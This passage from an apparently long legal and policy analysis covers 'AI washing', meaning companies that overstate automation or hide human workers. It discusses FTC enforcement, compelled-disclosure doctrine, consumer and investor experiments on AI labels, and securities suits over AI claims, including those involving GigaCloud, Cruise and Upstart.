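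This reasoning is weakest when applied to the 24 heaviest users. The commissioners answered that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone had published the reviews. But that answer rests on a lack of evidence rather than a principle. If investigators had traced a few thousand posted reviews to those accounts and found that Rytr had ignored complaints about them, the FTC could probably have brought a case under its own third heading. The Rytr case therefore protects toolmakers less than the rhetoric about pencils suggests.

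The commissioners also did not weigh innovation against consumer protection. They found the burden on Rytr undue because Rytr had not broken the law, so it is unclear how they would treat a burdensome order based on a real violation. They promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example.

Suppose, for example, that the drive-through ordering vendor licenses its synthetic voice from another company. The voice works equally well whether software or a typist takes the order, so the voice company would generally be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the vendor was deceiving restaurant chains. The vendor can't use the same defense, because it made the "no human involved" claim itself.

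The ruling on unfairness may matter more to people who want a disclosure duty. The FTC once used its unfairness authority to make insulation sellers publish a standard figure, and it could try the same with automation rates. After Rytr, it would presumably need evidence that hidden workers injure buyers, not just that buyers are curious about them.

None of this binds a court or a future commission. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, observed that the original case appeared to be the first to use the "means and instrumentalities" charge against a tool that was not inherently deceptive. Setting that case aside mostly returned the law to where it was in the summer of 2024.

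### Free speech and required statements

The First Amendment does not give companies a right to advertise falsely. Since *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court has protected commercial speech only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. Even groups that strongly oppose government control of speech accept this. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) described the FTC's cases against Workado, DoNotPay and Air AI as the correct use of its powers, because each concerned what a company had told consumers its product could do.

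Requiring a company to say something is harder to justify. The main precedent is *Zauderer* (1985), in which an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under its test, the government can require advertisers to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

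In *NIFLA* (2018), the Court ruled against two notices that California required of pregnancy clinics. Licensed clinics had to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. That notice was not about the clinics' own services, and abortion is a controversial subject. Unlicensed clinics had to disclose that they had no license. This was a plain fact, but the state had not shown that the problem was more than hypothetical, and in some places the clinics would have had to include the notice in their advertisements in as many as 13 languages.

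Suppose a law made drive-through vendors tell restaurant chains, "People complete some of these orders." The statement is about the vendor's own service, and the vendor's records can show whether it is true. A percentage would also be factual if the law specified whose actions to count. Whether a typist entered a particular order doesn't become controversial just because people disagree about whether companies should send such work overseas.

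The wording of a required disclosure could still cause problems. In 2015, a federal appeals court struck down a rule that made companies say some of their products had not been found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in central Africa. The court objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself". A required statement that a service is "not genuine AI" would face a similar objection, and it would also need an agreed definition of AI, which does not exist.

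Showing a real harm is the most difficult part. If the vendor advertises "AI-powered ordering", the case looks much like *Zauderer*, because disclosing the missing fact would correct an impression that the vendor created. If the vendor promises only "fast, accurate ordering", the government would need another justification. In 2014 an appeals court allowed country-of-origin labels on meat for reasons other than preventing deception, but judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. It would therefore be safer to limit the duty to AI-branded services, and a vendor could then avoid the disclosure by dropping the AI claim.

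The burden of a disclosure depends mostly on where it must appear. One line in a contract is almost no burden, whereas a notice spoken in several languages before every hamburger order would invite comparison with the clinics. A requirement to give business buyers a short factual statement seems likely to survive a constitutional challenge. The constitutional argument supports drafting the duty carefully but is a poor reason to reject it.

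### How far a deception theory can stretch

Supporters of restraint also fear that a government with broad power to police misleading impressions will use it for other purposes, and their best recent example comes from Ferguson's own FTC.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". In response, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, 2026. According to DiResta, the FTC reasons that AI companies market their systems as tools for producing the best output possible within technical limits, so consumers reasonably expect the systems to aim for truth and accuracy. By this reasoning, a company deceives consumers if it designs its system to pursue some other objective without disclosing it.

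According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not treat "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models produce because of their technical limitations, as deliberate steering. A company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often hallucinations occur. It could avoid liability for steering by disclosing its other objectives prominently enough to change what users expect.

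Like the half-truth case against hidden typists, the argument is that general marketing creates an assumption that an undisclosed fact contradicts. If calling a chatbot helpful implies a promise about its goals, then "smart ordering" surely implies that software takes the order. The FTC could use this theory against nearly every vendor with hidden workers, without a new disclosure law.

Critics said the FTC's proposal lacked evidence. Keith Fentonmiller wrote in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that it identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation noted that the proposal cited no survey of what users expect, although it included a reminder that companies must substantiate their own claims. They found evidence against the proposal in its own footnotes, which quote xAI's promise of "unfiltered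 answers" from Grok and Anthropic's promise that Claude is "safe, accurate, and secure". Users who see those advertisements have reason to expect different things from the two products.

The groups also argued that the FTC had reversed the usual remedy. A company that makes a false claim can normally stop making it, but here it would have to redesign its model or publish a disclaimer about its own ideology. Fentonmiller gave the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly advertises its Catholic outlook and claims to tell the truth. The FTC would have to decide whether disclosing that outlook adequately qualifies the claim. In 2004, the agency refused to consider whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because its chairman thought the First Amendment left that judgment to the public.

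Others were more sympathetic to parts of the proposal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that state AI laws such as Colorado's raise free-speech problems. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the policy group TechFreedom, agreed that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), however, wanted the FTC to withdraw the whole statement because it exceeded the powers Congress had granted. The statement is also hard to reconcile with Ferguson's warning in the Rytr dissent that "we should not bend the law to get at AI".

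The critics seem right about the evidence, and the same objection applies to hidden workers. An agency that wants to treat "smart ordering" as a promise of full automation should find out what restaurant managers think it means. The objection about government deciding what is true applies much less, because an agency can count the orders that typists entered without judging whether a chatbot's view of history is biased.

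The FTC does not appear to have adopted the statement. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and the FTC seems not to have announced a final version since. If adopted, the statement would give companies notice of how the FTC intends to use its powers, but it would not bind the courts.

### Simulating a product with people

Startups have a more practical argument for restraint. Using people to imitate unfinished software is a normal and often sensible way to develop it. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" test, after the man behind the curtain. In the early 1980s, IBM researchers studied a "listening typewriter" long before computers could take ordinary dictation. When participants spoke, a typist in another room typed their words, which appeared on a screen as if the machine had recognized them.

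A drive-through vendor could put six typists behind a synthetic voice and find out within a month whether drivers hate talking to a machine, before it spends two years building one. The typists would also produce correct examples for training the software and keep customers from getting the wrong food in the meantime. If the law treated every hidden typist as evidence of fraud, companies might skip the test or remove the typists too early.

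Secrecy can even be necessary, because people behave differently when they know that a person is listening. But the vendor only has to keep the secret from the people whose behavior it is studying, here the drivers. The restaurant chain and investors can know everything without spoiling the test. An honest vendor might tell the chain that people will enter most orders during a three-month trial in five restaurants, and that it hopes to automate the work later. The chain can then decide whether the trial is worth its time.

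Using typists made the trial informative, but the vendor makes a false claim if it then sells the service to 500 restaurants as finished automation while still relying on typists. The chain is by then signing a long contract and perhaps cutting staff, rather than helping to test an idea, and it does so on the understanding that software does the work. The government's case against Nate's founder similarly rests on what he allegedly told investors about the contractors, since hiring them was legal.

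Running a trial doesn't excuse every harm to users either. If a startup tests a receipt-reading app by having strangers read the receipts, users lose their privacy whether or not they paid. The startup should at least tell them that staff may see what they upload, even if this makes the test slightly less realistic.

Founders also have to talk about the future, and they tend to be optimistic. Vague enthusiasm is usually safe as puffery, but forecasts with numbers need some basis. Suppose the vendor's automation rate rose from 25% to 40% in six months. At that pace, it would reach 70% in another year. The vendor could reasonably project 70% if it stated its assumption that the pace would continue, but it would have little basis for predicting 95%, and no basis for advertising 70% as its current rate.

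Supporters of restraint can fairly object that Section 5 makes no exception for honest mistakes, so a founder who misreads a dashboard is as liable as one who lies. The FTC generally can't seek civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, which makes the rule less harsh. For an honest mistake, an order to stop making the claim seems about right, although legal fees and bad publicity could still hurt a small company badly.

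### Contracts, refunds and reputation

Buyers can often protect themselves against a disappointing service by contract, without a regulator. A large restaurant chain could require that at least 90 in 100 orders go through without human involvement, demand access to the logs, and pay less when the vendor falls short. This may work better than any statute, because the two sides can choose the measure that matters to them. Small buyers, though, will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

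Refunds work for defects that buyers notice. A restaurant that gets correct orders from hidden typists has no reason to complain until the price goes up or the call center closes, and by then the vendor may have no money to return. A refund also doesn't compensate a business that dismissed its own staff because it believed the advertising. And the promise of a refund can itself be false, as the FTC alleged in its case against Air AI (DiResta).

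Reputation has a similar limitation, since it depends on someone finding out. Nate could not raise more money after the press questioned its use of AI, well before the government took any action. But by then investors had already put in tens of millions of dollars.

These remedies are most convincing for a cheap monthly subscription whose results the buyer can easily check. A shop owner who dislikes an AI writing tool can cancel it after 30 days and lose $29. A chain with a five-year ordering contract can't leave so easily. If strangers have already read a customer's receipts, canceling won't restore the customer's privacy.

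## Whether the AI label changes what buyers believe and choose

People who favor restraint can also question how much harm a false AI label does. If restaurant managers would sign the same contract whether or not the brochure mentioned AI, the false claim did them little harm, and regulators probably have better uses for their time. US law mostly avoids this question by presuming that buyers care about the claims companies choose to make.

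### The presumption of materiality

An agency rarely has to prove that an advertising claim affected anyone's choice. Under its 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it extends that presumption in two ways that are relevant to hidden workers. It infers that an implied claim is material when it has evidence that the seller intended to make it. It also presumes that an omitted fact is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary customer would need it to evaluate the service. If a vendor's emails showed that it chose the phrase "smart ordering" to make managers think no people were involved, the FTC would not need a survey showing that the managers cared.

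Courts have accepted this approach. Novartis, which sold Doan's back-pain pills, did not dispute on appeal that its advertisements made a misleading implied claim. It argued only that the claim was not material. The federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that it was material, in an opinion available on FindLaw.

Critics think the FTC has made the materiality requirement too easy to meet. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2017) objected to the agency's settlement with Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through their phones. It argued that the FTC was acting as if it no longer had to establish materiality at all, and was doing so through settlements that no court reviewed.

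The presumption rests on a remark by the Supreme Court that a business willing to promote something probably believes customers are interested in it. But the Court limited this to cases without "factors that would distort the decision to advertise". Investors could be such a factor. If a startup puts "AI-powered" on its homepage mainly for venture capitalists to read, the phrase is poor evidence of what customers want. Sellers can rebut the presumption with evidence, so it matters whether experiments support it.

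A claim can also be material without affecting the decision to buy. The FTC brought a case against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter, which could affect only what owners did with a car they already had. Similarly, a customer who would have bought a receipt-reading app anyway might upload fewer receipts after learning that strangers read them.

### Expectations of a mouse with no AI in it

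A recent experiment compared what people expect from a product with what they get. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click back and forth between targets on a screen. Each student used the same office mouse under three descriptions, in random order. In one round, the researchers presented it as an ordinary mouse. In another, they said machine learning would correct jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the third, the student rested one hand on a sensor that supposedly let an AI model adjust the cursor to heart rate and sweat. The researchers also staged a small setup error to make the AI seem real.

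Before each round, students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other setups. The researchers measured performance using Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing. In its basic form, the difficulty of hitting a target is log₂(2D/W) bits, where D is its distance and W is its width, so doubling the distance adds one bit. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives a score in bits per second.

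| Average result | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Pointing performance (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Perceived usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Expectations rose by about two points on a seven-point scale, while pointing performance differed by about 1%, which chance could easily explain. Workload ratings did not differ reliably either. The lower usability score for the sensor version is less clear because one statistical test found a difference among the three versions, but another, better suited to the data, did not.

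This is good evidence that false claims about AI can raise expectations, but weaker evidence that the word "AI" does so on its own. The students also heard a specific promise about what the AI would do. They might have expected just as much from "precision tracking software", which the experiment didn't test. Asking them to compare the setups may also have hinted at the answer. With 28 students, almost all from technical fields, the researchers could have missed a small change in performance.

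Von Felten and colleagues summarize earlier studies that come closer to testing the label alone. In one, people judged the same system to be more complex and competent when researchers called it "AI" than when they used terms such as "computer", but in some settings also less fair and less trustworthy. In another, calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not whether they followed its advice. The label therefore seems to affect beliefs, but people don't always act on them.

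Evidence about satisfaction after use is mixed. In an earlier experiment with sham AI, participants still rated their performance higher after the task, although it had not improved. The mouse experiment found no such effect on its rating scales, but in interviews students described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster, and none suspected a deception even when asked directly. This weakens the argument that refunds and reputation will discipline sellers, because both depend on buyers noticing that something is wrong.

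### Willingness to buy

The best-known research on AI labels surveyed more than 1,000 US adults and found that products described as using AI were consistently less popular, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). In one survey, two groups read descriptions of a smart TV that differed only in whether they included the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Survey says AI is more buzzkill than buzzword for marketing*. The group that saw the phrase was less likely to want the TV. The researchers found similar results across eight categories of products and services and attributed them to lower emotional trust. TechSpot reported that the effect was smaller for low-risk products such as vacuum cleaners.

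According to Fortune (2024), about 200 participants saw products labeled either "AI-powered" or "high tech". Because "high tech" is itself a selling point, a product could do worse with an AI label than with a "high tech" label and still do better than with no label. These surveys are also more than two years old, and people's feelings about AI may have changed as they have used it more.

A newer experiment found that people can be more willing to buy when an AI, rather than a person, is responsible for moral compliance, which roughly means making sure that moral rules are followed. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 participants considered either an AI or a human in that role. Purchase intentions averaged 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the human for products where moral risk was less obvious, and 4.86 and 4.48 where it was more obvious.

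This comparison is closer to the case of a restaurant chain that thinks it is buying software but gets human typists. But people may prefer a machine for enforcing rules because it has no friends to protect and no bonus to earn, and those advantages matter little for taking food orders.

### Why an unpopular label can still be material

The Washington State surveys would be a poor defense for a vendor accused of falsely advertising AI. Even if they showed that the label only hurt the vendor's own sales, a claim that drives buyers away still affects their choice. To rebut the presumption, the vendor would need evidence that buyers choose the same way with or without the claim.

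An AI label may change many buyers' decisions even if its average effect on sales is near zero. Suppose a vendor makes an offer to 100 restaurant managers, and adding "AI-powered" persuades 15 who would otherwise have declined but puts off 20 who would have accepted. Sales fall by only five, although the label changed 35 decisions. If the label is false, 15 managers have signed a contract because of something untrue. The 20 who declined may have missed a service they would have liked, but the vendor bears most of that loss.

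A price difference can reveal a preference among some buyers that an average across all buyers hides. In the Anacin case, the FTC endorsed the reasoning that a large price gap between Anacin and plain aspirin would be evidence of materiality, since it would suggest that buyers paid extra for a special ingredient they believed Anacin contained. An agency could make the same argument if a vendor charged 30 cents for each "fully automated" order while an equally accurate competitor that openly used typists could charge only 25. The 5-cent difference would suggest that some buyers valued automation, even if many others disliked it.

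### Reactions when the truth comes out

Buyers who didn't care about a claim when they signed up may still resent it later if they learn it was a lie. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, cited earlier on companies that hide their AI, also tested how people react when a company falsely claims to use it. They asked 401 US adults to imagine buying health insurance from a fictional company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In every version of the scenario, the buyer then fell ill, received less coverage than expected, and learned whether AI had calculated the amount. Participants rated their attitude toward the insurer and their likelihood of renewing on seven-point scales.

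| Attitude / likelihood of renewing | Insurer said it used AI | Insurer said it used no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI calculated the coverage | 2.49 / 2.04 | 2.12 / 1.95 |
| AI did not calculate the coverage | 2.44 / 2.22 | 3.39 / 3.06 |

The insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored about the same as the one that truthfully claimed it, so the researchers concluded that "deceptive boasting has no effects". On this evidence, customers don't punish AI washing.

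That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison. An insurer that uses no AI can't become an honest AI user by changing its advertising, but it can honestly say that it uses none. Compared with saying that, falsely claiming to use AI lowered its scores by nearly a full point on attitude and more than 0.8 points on renewal. With about 100 people in each group, differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

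The second comparison has a problem too, because the claim to use AI may have put participants off whether or not it was true. Three of the four insurers got similarly poor scores, and the exception was the one that neither used AI nor claimed to. Perhaps participants disliked any connection between AI and their coverage. Every story also ended in disappointment, and even the insurer that honestly said it used AI scored only about 2 out of 7 on renewal, which left little room for an insurer that lied to score lower.

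Participants who learned that the insurer had not used AI never learned what it had used instead, which could have been clerks or a simple formula, so the experiment can't show how customers react to hidden workers. Customers might be pleased with the extra care if they learned that a person quietly checked every order, but furious if they learned that a person read their medical bills.

### Investors

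If the AI label puts off many customers, some companies may still use it because they don't know about the effect or because their own customers feel differently. Another likely reason is that investors respond to it. In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become an AI computing business, although it had no history in the field. Its shares rose about 600% that afternoon, according to *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026). By June the company had a new name, Smartbird, and $100 million in financing, but no customers or data centers, according to *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026). None of this required a false statement, but it is an extreme example of how much investors can care about AI before a company has done anything with it.

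Boyuan Li's *AI Washing* (2025) examines 721 US public companies outside the technology sector. It compares how much executives talked about AI in their prepared remarks on earnings calls between 2016 and 2024 with the share of each company's jobs that involved AI, based on employee resumes. More talk about AI did not predict more AI staff at a company over the next two years.

Investors rewarded AI talk anyway. An increase of one standard deviation in that talk went with an extra return of about 0.25% over the three days around an earnings announcement, or $2.5 million for a company worth $1 billion. AI hiring had no such immediate effect. Li later reported in a conference poster that over the following year, the gains from talk turned into a loss of 1.9%, while a comparable increase in AI staff went with a gain of 9.3%.

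The poster also reports that companies talked much more about AI on earnings calls in the week before a share offering, without employing more AI staff. The market reward for this talk was roughly seven times as large as at other times. Investors' mistakes are particularly harmful then, because the company is about to sell them shares at the inflated price.

Research on other companies has found a similar rise and fall. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) scored Chinese listed companies on how often their reports mentioned AI and on an AI model's rating of how exaggerated their investor slides were. Companies with high scores beat the market for three to six months, then trailed it over the rest of the year. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, which also uses earnings calls, reports that overvaluation lasts about three quarters.

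These studies are limited as evidence about AI washing. A company that talks about AI without hiring for it isn't necessarily making false claims, since plans change and companies can retrain existing staff. The return figures are correlations, so something else may have moved the share prices. Li also left out technology companies, which presumably include most sellers of AI-branded services. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite an estimate that startups that mention AI attract 15% to 50% more investment, but these startups may differ from others in many other ways.

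Still, it makes sense that AI would matter more to investors than to users, since an investor's return depends on how cheaply the company can grow. Analysts can provide direct evidence of this interest, as they did in the SEC's case against Presto. Some investors can also check a company's claims in person, which app users can't do. Wen and Guo found that long-term institutions such as social security funds reduced their holdings in companies whose talk about AI exceeded their spending on it, partly because these institutions had inspected the companies in person.

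The investor evidence weakens the reasoning behind the presumption of materiality in consumer cases. If companies advertise AI largely to impress investors, their advertising is weaker evidence of what customers want. This matters mainly for bare phrases like "AI-powered". Claims like "98% accurate" describe how well the product works, and the FTC treats them as material for separate reasons. "No human involved" falls between a bare label and a performance claim. It probably matters to a restaurant chain worried about future prices and to anyone uploading private documents, but perhaps not to a drive-through customer.

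### Experiments that would settle more

The consumer experiments relied on students and survey volunteers, none of whom spent their own money. In the experiments about buying, participants said what they would do in hypothetical situations. A restaurant chain, by contrast, would compare prices, run a trial and perhaps ask the vendor's other customers.

A company that reads receipts could run a much better test, provided its software handles most receipts and its staff complete the rest. It could randomly show visitors to its website one of three descriptions:

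- "We read your receipts."
- "AI reads your receipts."
- "AI reads your receipts, and our staff complete the ones it can't."

Comparing sign-ups for the first two descriptions would show the effect of the AI label, and comparing the last two would show the effect of disclosing the human involvement. If about 5% of visitors normally sign up, the company would need roughly 8,000 visitors per description to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 6%. To protect customers' privacy, it could tell everyone about the staff after they sign up but before they upload anything, then count how many leave. It should probably consult the FTC first, because "AI reads your receipts" could count as a deceptive first contact.

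Sign-up rates would only show the average effect, so customers who like AI could still cancel out those who dislike it. The company could offer a separate group a choice between a software-only plan and a staff-checked plan, and vary the price difference. Customers who pay extra for either plan show that they care whether staff are involved.

A vendor that sells to restaurant chains will never have 24,000 potential customers to test, but researchers could ask a few hundred purchasing managers to choose between realistic bids that vary in price, error rate and the share of orders that people complete. The choices would still be hypothetical, but these managers make such decisions for a living. If they were indifferent between 25% and 95% automation once a contract fixed the price and error rate, a vendor that secretly used people to enter orders would have a fairly good argument that its customers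 only wanted correct orders.

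## How courts separate a false AI claim from sales talk

Even if buyers care a lot about AI, a vendor that advertises "AI-powered ordering" may escape liability because the phrase is too vague to be false. Supporters of restraint think this is often the right result. Supporters of ordinary law reply that judges have long distinguished facts from boasts and can do the same for AI.

Most of the relevant rulings come from shareholder suits. The consulting firm CRA (2026) counted 87 such suits related to AI, and they made up about a tenth of securities class actions filed in early 2026. Nearly all the rulings so far respond to a company's request to dismiss the case before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would add up to a violation. Investors must give details about why each statement was misleading and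 about the speaker's state of mind.

A court that lets a claim proceed has therefore not found that the company lied, nor does a dismissal mean that the AI works. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) compared nine of these rulings, and the companies won at least a partial dismissal in all of them. Despite earlier predictions, AI cases were no more likely to survive than the average securities case.

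### What "AI" must mean before it can be false

People disagree about what AI is partly because some definitions name a technique and others name a result. Gartner's definition names a technique, since it requires software to change its behavior without explicit programming. If AI instead means software that does what normally takes human intelligence, what counts as AI changes as people get used to machines. Route planning grew out of AI research, but few drivers would now call their satellite navigation AI. The EU's AI Act covers systems that "infer" from their inputs how to produce outputs, which leaves lawyers to argue about whether software that follows hand-written rules meets that test.

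This problem is central to a dispute over the cosmetics company Oddity. A short seller, meaning an investor who profits when a share price falls, alleged that the AI Oddity used to match customers to makeup was little more than a questionnaire. Shareholders then sued, and the case was still undecided in May 2026. If Oddity matched customers by applying hand-written rules to their answers, the product would fail Gartner's test but might pass a looser one.

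A claimant can avoid the argument by proving that the product contains nothing anyone would reasonably call AI, but a small amount of real AI may defeat this approach. In April 2026 Judge Jamel Semper dismissed a suit by investors who alleged that Innodata, a data engineering company, lacked AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Innodata Defeats Investor Suit Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings* (2026), the investors' own witnesses, all former employees, admitted that the company had at least one working AI product. The judge also found the witnesses' testimony too vague, but let the investors try again.

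The drive-through vendor from earlier sections could make the same argument. Its software completes 25 of every 100 orders without human help, so "AI-powered" is not entirely false. A restaurant chain would have to show that the phrase implies AI does most of the work.

### From "smart" to "95% of orders"

As a vendor's claim gets more specific, the claimant has to prove less about what the words mean, and the case depends more on the vendor's records.

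| Vendor's claim | What would make it false or misleading | What a claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| "Smart ordering" | Buyers understand it to mean that software enters the orders, and typists do | What buyers understand, usually by survey, and who enters the orders |
| "AI-powered ordering" | The product has no AI, or far less than the phrase implies | What is in the product and, if it has some AI, what buyers think the AI does |
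| "Fully automated ordering" | People routinely enter or correct orders | That they do, and that the phrase meant more than "no cashier needed" |
| "95% of orders without human intervention" | The true share is materially lower | The share in the vendor's logs, and that "human" included its remote workers |

In suits between competitors under the Lanham Act, a court can presume that a literally false advertisement deceived buyers. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) gives the example of a product described as "AI-powered" that has no AI component. If the advertisement is at most misleading, because it says only "smart" or "intelligent", the company suing typically needs a survey or similar evidence of what buyers understood. It must also show that the claim mattered to buyers and probably cost it business.

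A competitor might show one group of restaurant managers the drive-through vendor's advertisement for "smart ordering" and another group the same advertisement without "smart", then ask both who enters the orders. If 45% of the first group and 25% of the second answered that software does it alone, the word "smart" would account for the difference of 20 percentage points. Courts have often accepted differences of roughly that size as evidence of deception. The competitor would not need the survey if the vendor had advertised "no human involved", because that claim is literally false.

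A competitor that sues can ask for an early order to stop the advertising, which may matter more than damages awarded years later. It is hard to say how well this works for AI claims. Troutman Pepper Locke says competitors are already suing over AI washing, but the only AI case it discusses in detail is a consumer suit against Apple.

### Boasts, comparisons and opinions

Investors sued Upstart, which uses AI to decide who gets a loan, over how it had described its model. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed the claim over Upstart's phrase "fairly magical thing" as one of several "loosely optimistic statements that cannot be objectively verified", according to Bloomberg Law's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies*. But the judge let the investors sue over statements that the model had a "significant advantage" over "traditional FICO-based models", which rely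 on standard US credit scores, and that it could "respond very dynamically" to changes in the economy.

Upstart's claim of a "significant advantage" seems to have been factual because it compared the company's model with a known alternative on measurable results, even though the phrase sounds almost as vague as "magical". According to Mealey's (2023), the claim was about approving more loans at lower rates than traditional systems. An analyst could check that against loan records, but could not check whether a model is magical.

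Judges don't apply this distinction consistently. In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, a California court treated Tesla's description of its self-driving technology as "superhuman" as vague corporate optimism, according to the Daily Journal. But the word arguably also compares the technology with human drivers, since both have crash rates.

In the case over Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, investors challenged the more specific claim that its cars were "safer than a human driver". The judge dismissed that part for a different reason (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, 2025). The investors had described many cases of erratic driving by Cruise cars but gave no facts about how erratically people drive, so the judge could not compare the two.

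In an FTC case over the same sentence, the burden would start with the company. The agency can ask what evidence the company had before it advertised, as it did when DoNotPay compared its chatbot with lawyers. A company that had made no such comparison itself would probably lose to the FTC but could still defeat its investors. Rulings in shareholder suits are therefore a poor guide to what a company may safely tell its customers.

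Companies also protect themselves by phrasing claims as opinions. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, won dismissal of a suit over its AI claims in August 2025, partly because its executives kept using phrases such as "we believe" and "we think". Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, call such qualifiers "an effective defensive tool". But since 2015 the Supreme Court has recognized that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out facts that undercut its basis. Adding "we believe" therefore gives little protection to a founder who claims an automation rate of 95% after seeing a rate of 25%.

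GitLab's investors also objected to the sentence "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers". Polek (2026) reports in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* that the court found the challenged statements to be forecasts or puffery, and found that the investors had not adequately shown the statements were false. For this sentence, only the last reason is convincing, because the number of available features can be checked. Three former employees had complained of performance gaps, but none identified a feature that fell short.

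### Rulings on hidden human work

The ruling that best supports the view that "AI" can be a factual claim concerns GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods such as furniture. GigaCloud had told investors that it used "complex AI software" in its technology infrastructure. The investors alleged that it "relied on manual computations" and needed 100 IT employees to maintain the system. In January 2025 a New York judge held that they had adequately alleged a false statement, even though GigaCloud had given no accuracy figure or automation rate.

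In the GigaCloud case, the judge largely credited the allegations because they came from former employees in IT and the supply chain, who were in a position to know. The investors in the Innodata case had not given enough detail to show that the former employees they cited knew the relevant facts, according to MLex's *Innodata gets investor's amended US claims dismissed* (2026). The two cases may therefore have come out differently more because of the witnesses than because of the meaning of AI. GigaCloud later settled for $2.75 million, so nobody had to prove what its software did. A court approved the settlement in October 2025 (Kessler Topaz's *GigaCloud Technology Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*).

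In the GM case, Judge Shalina Kumar had to interpret several ways of saying that no person drives the car. She dismissed the claims over "fully driverless" and "fully autonomous", even though, according to the investors, Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. GM's executives had repeatedly explained that they meant no safety driver in the car, and Cruise's safety report and the press had disclosed the remote operators. Investors who knew this would not have expected a car that needed no human help.

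She reached a different conclusion about Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, who had told investors that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". She reasoned that by mentioning a loop, he had acknowledged that human involvement mattered, whether the person was in the car or elsewhere. A reasonable investor could take him to mean that the cars drove without human input, and the defendants did not dispute that people were involved.

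Cruise and GM had also described the cars as "Level 4", a term from an engineering standard. A Level 4 system must do all of the driving in the conditions it is designed for, and must bring the car to a safe stop when it can't continue. The investors alleged that remote operators took over parts of the driving 2% to 4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic. Judge Kumar found this enough to allege that "Level 4" was false. Because the term has a strict definition, a small amount of human driving could make it false, even though frequent help did not make "fully driverless" false.

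The opinion doesn't fit very well with Pao and colleagues' reading of it as a warning against jargon. In their view, technical claims survive because judges lack the expertise to assess them early on, while plain English versions fail. But "the human out of the loop" is fairly plain English, and the judge found that investors could reasonably believe it. "Fully driverless" failed because GM had told investors what it meant, and "Level 4" survived partly because the standard gave her a definition to apply.

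A vendor could follow GM's example by advertising "fully automated ordering" and stating, wherever the phrase appears, that remote staff help with difficult orders. But an explanation in a safety report would protect the vendor much less in a consumer case, because courts expect investors, but not ordinary customers, to take account of public information about a company.

To win, GM's investors had to prove more than falsity. Judge Kumar dismissed the "Level 4" claims against GM and its executives because the investors had not shown that these defendants knew how often remote operators took over. By February 2026 she had released them from the suit entirely, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). The remaining misstatements, about Cruise's readiness to run a driverless taxi business, were not made by GM or its executives.

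In the case over Zillow, the property website, investors allege that human involvement made the product worse. Zillow bought and resold homes, and promoted the algorithms that set its offers. According to the allegations in Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, in mid-2021 it began "Project Ketchup", in which staff tried to buy more homes by raising offers 4% to 8% above what the algorithm recommended. That would add $16,000 to $32,000 to a $400,000 offer.

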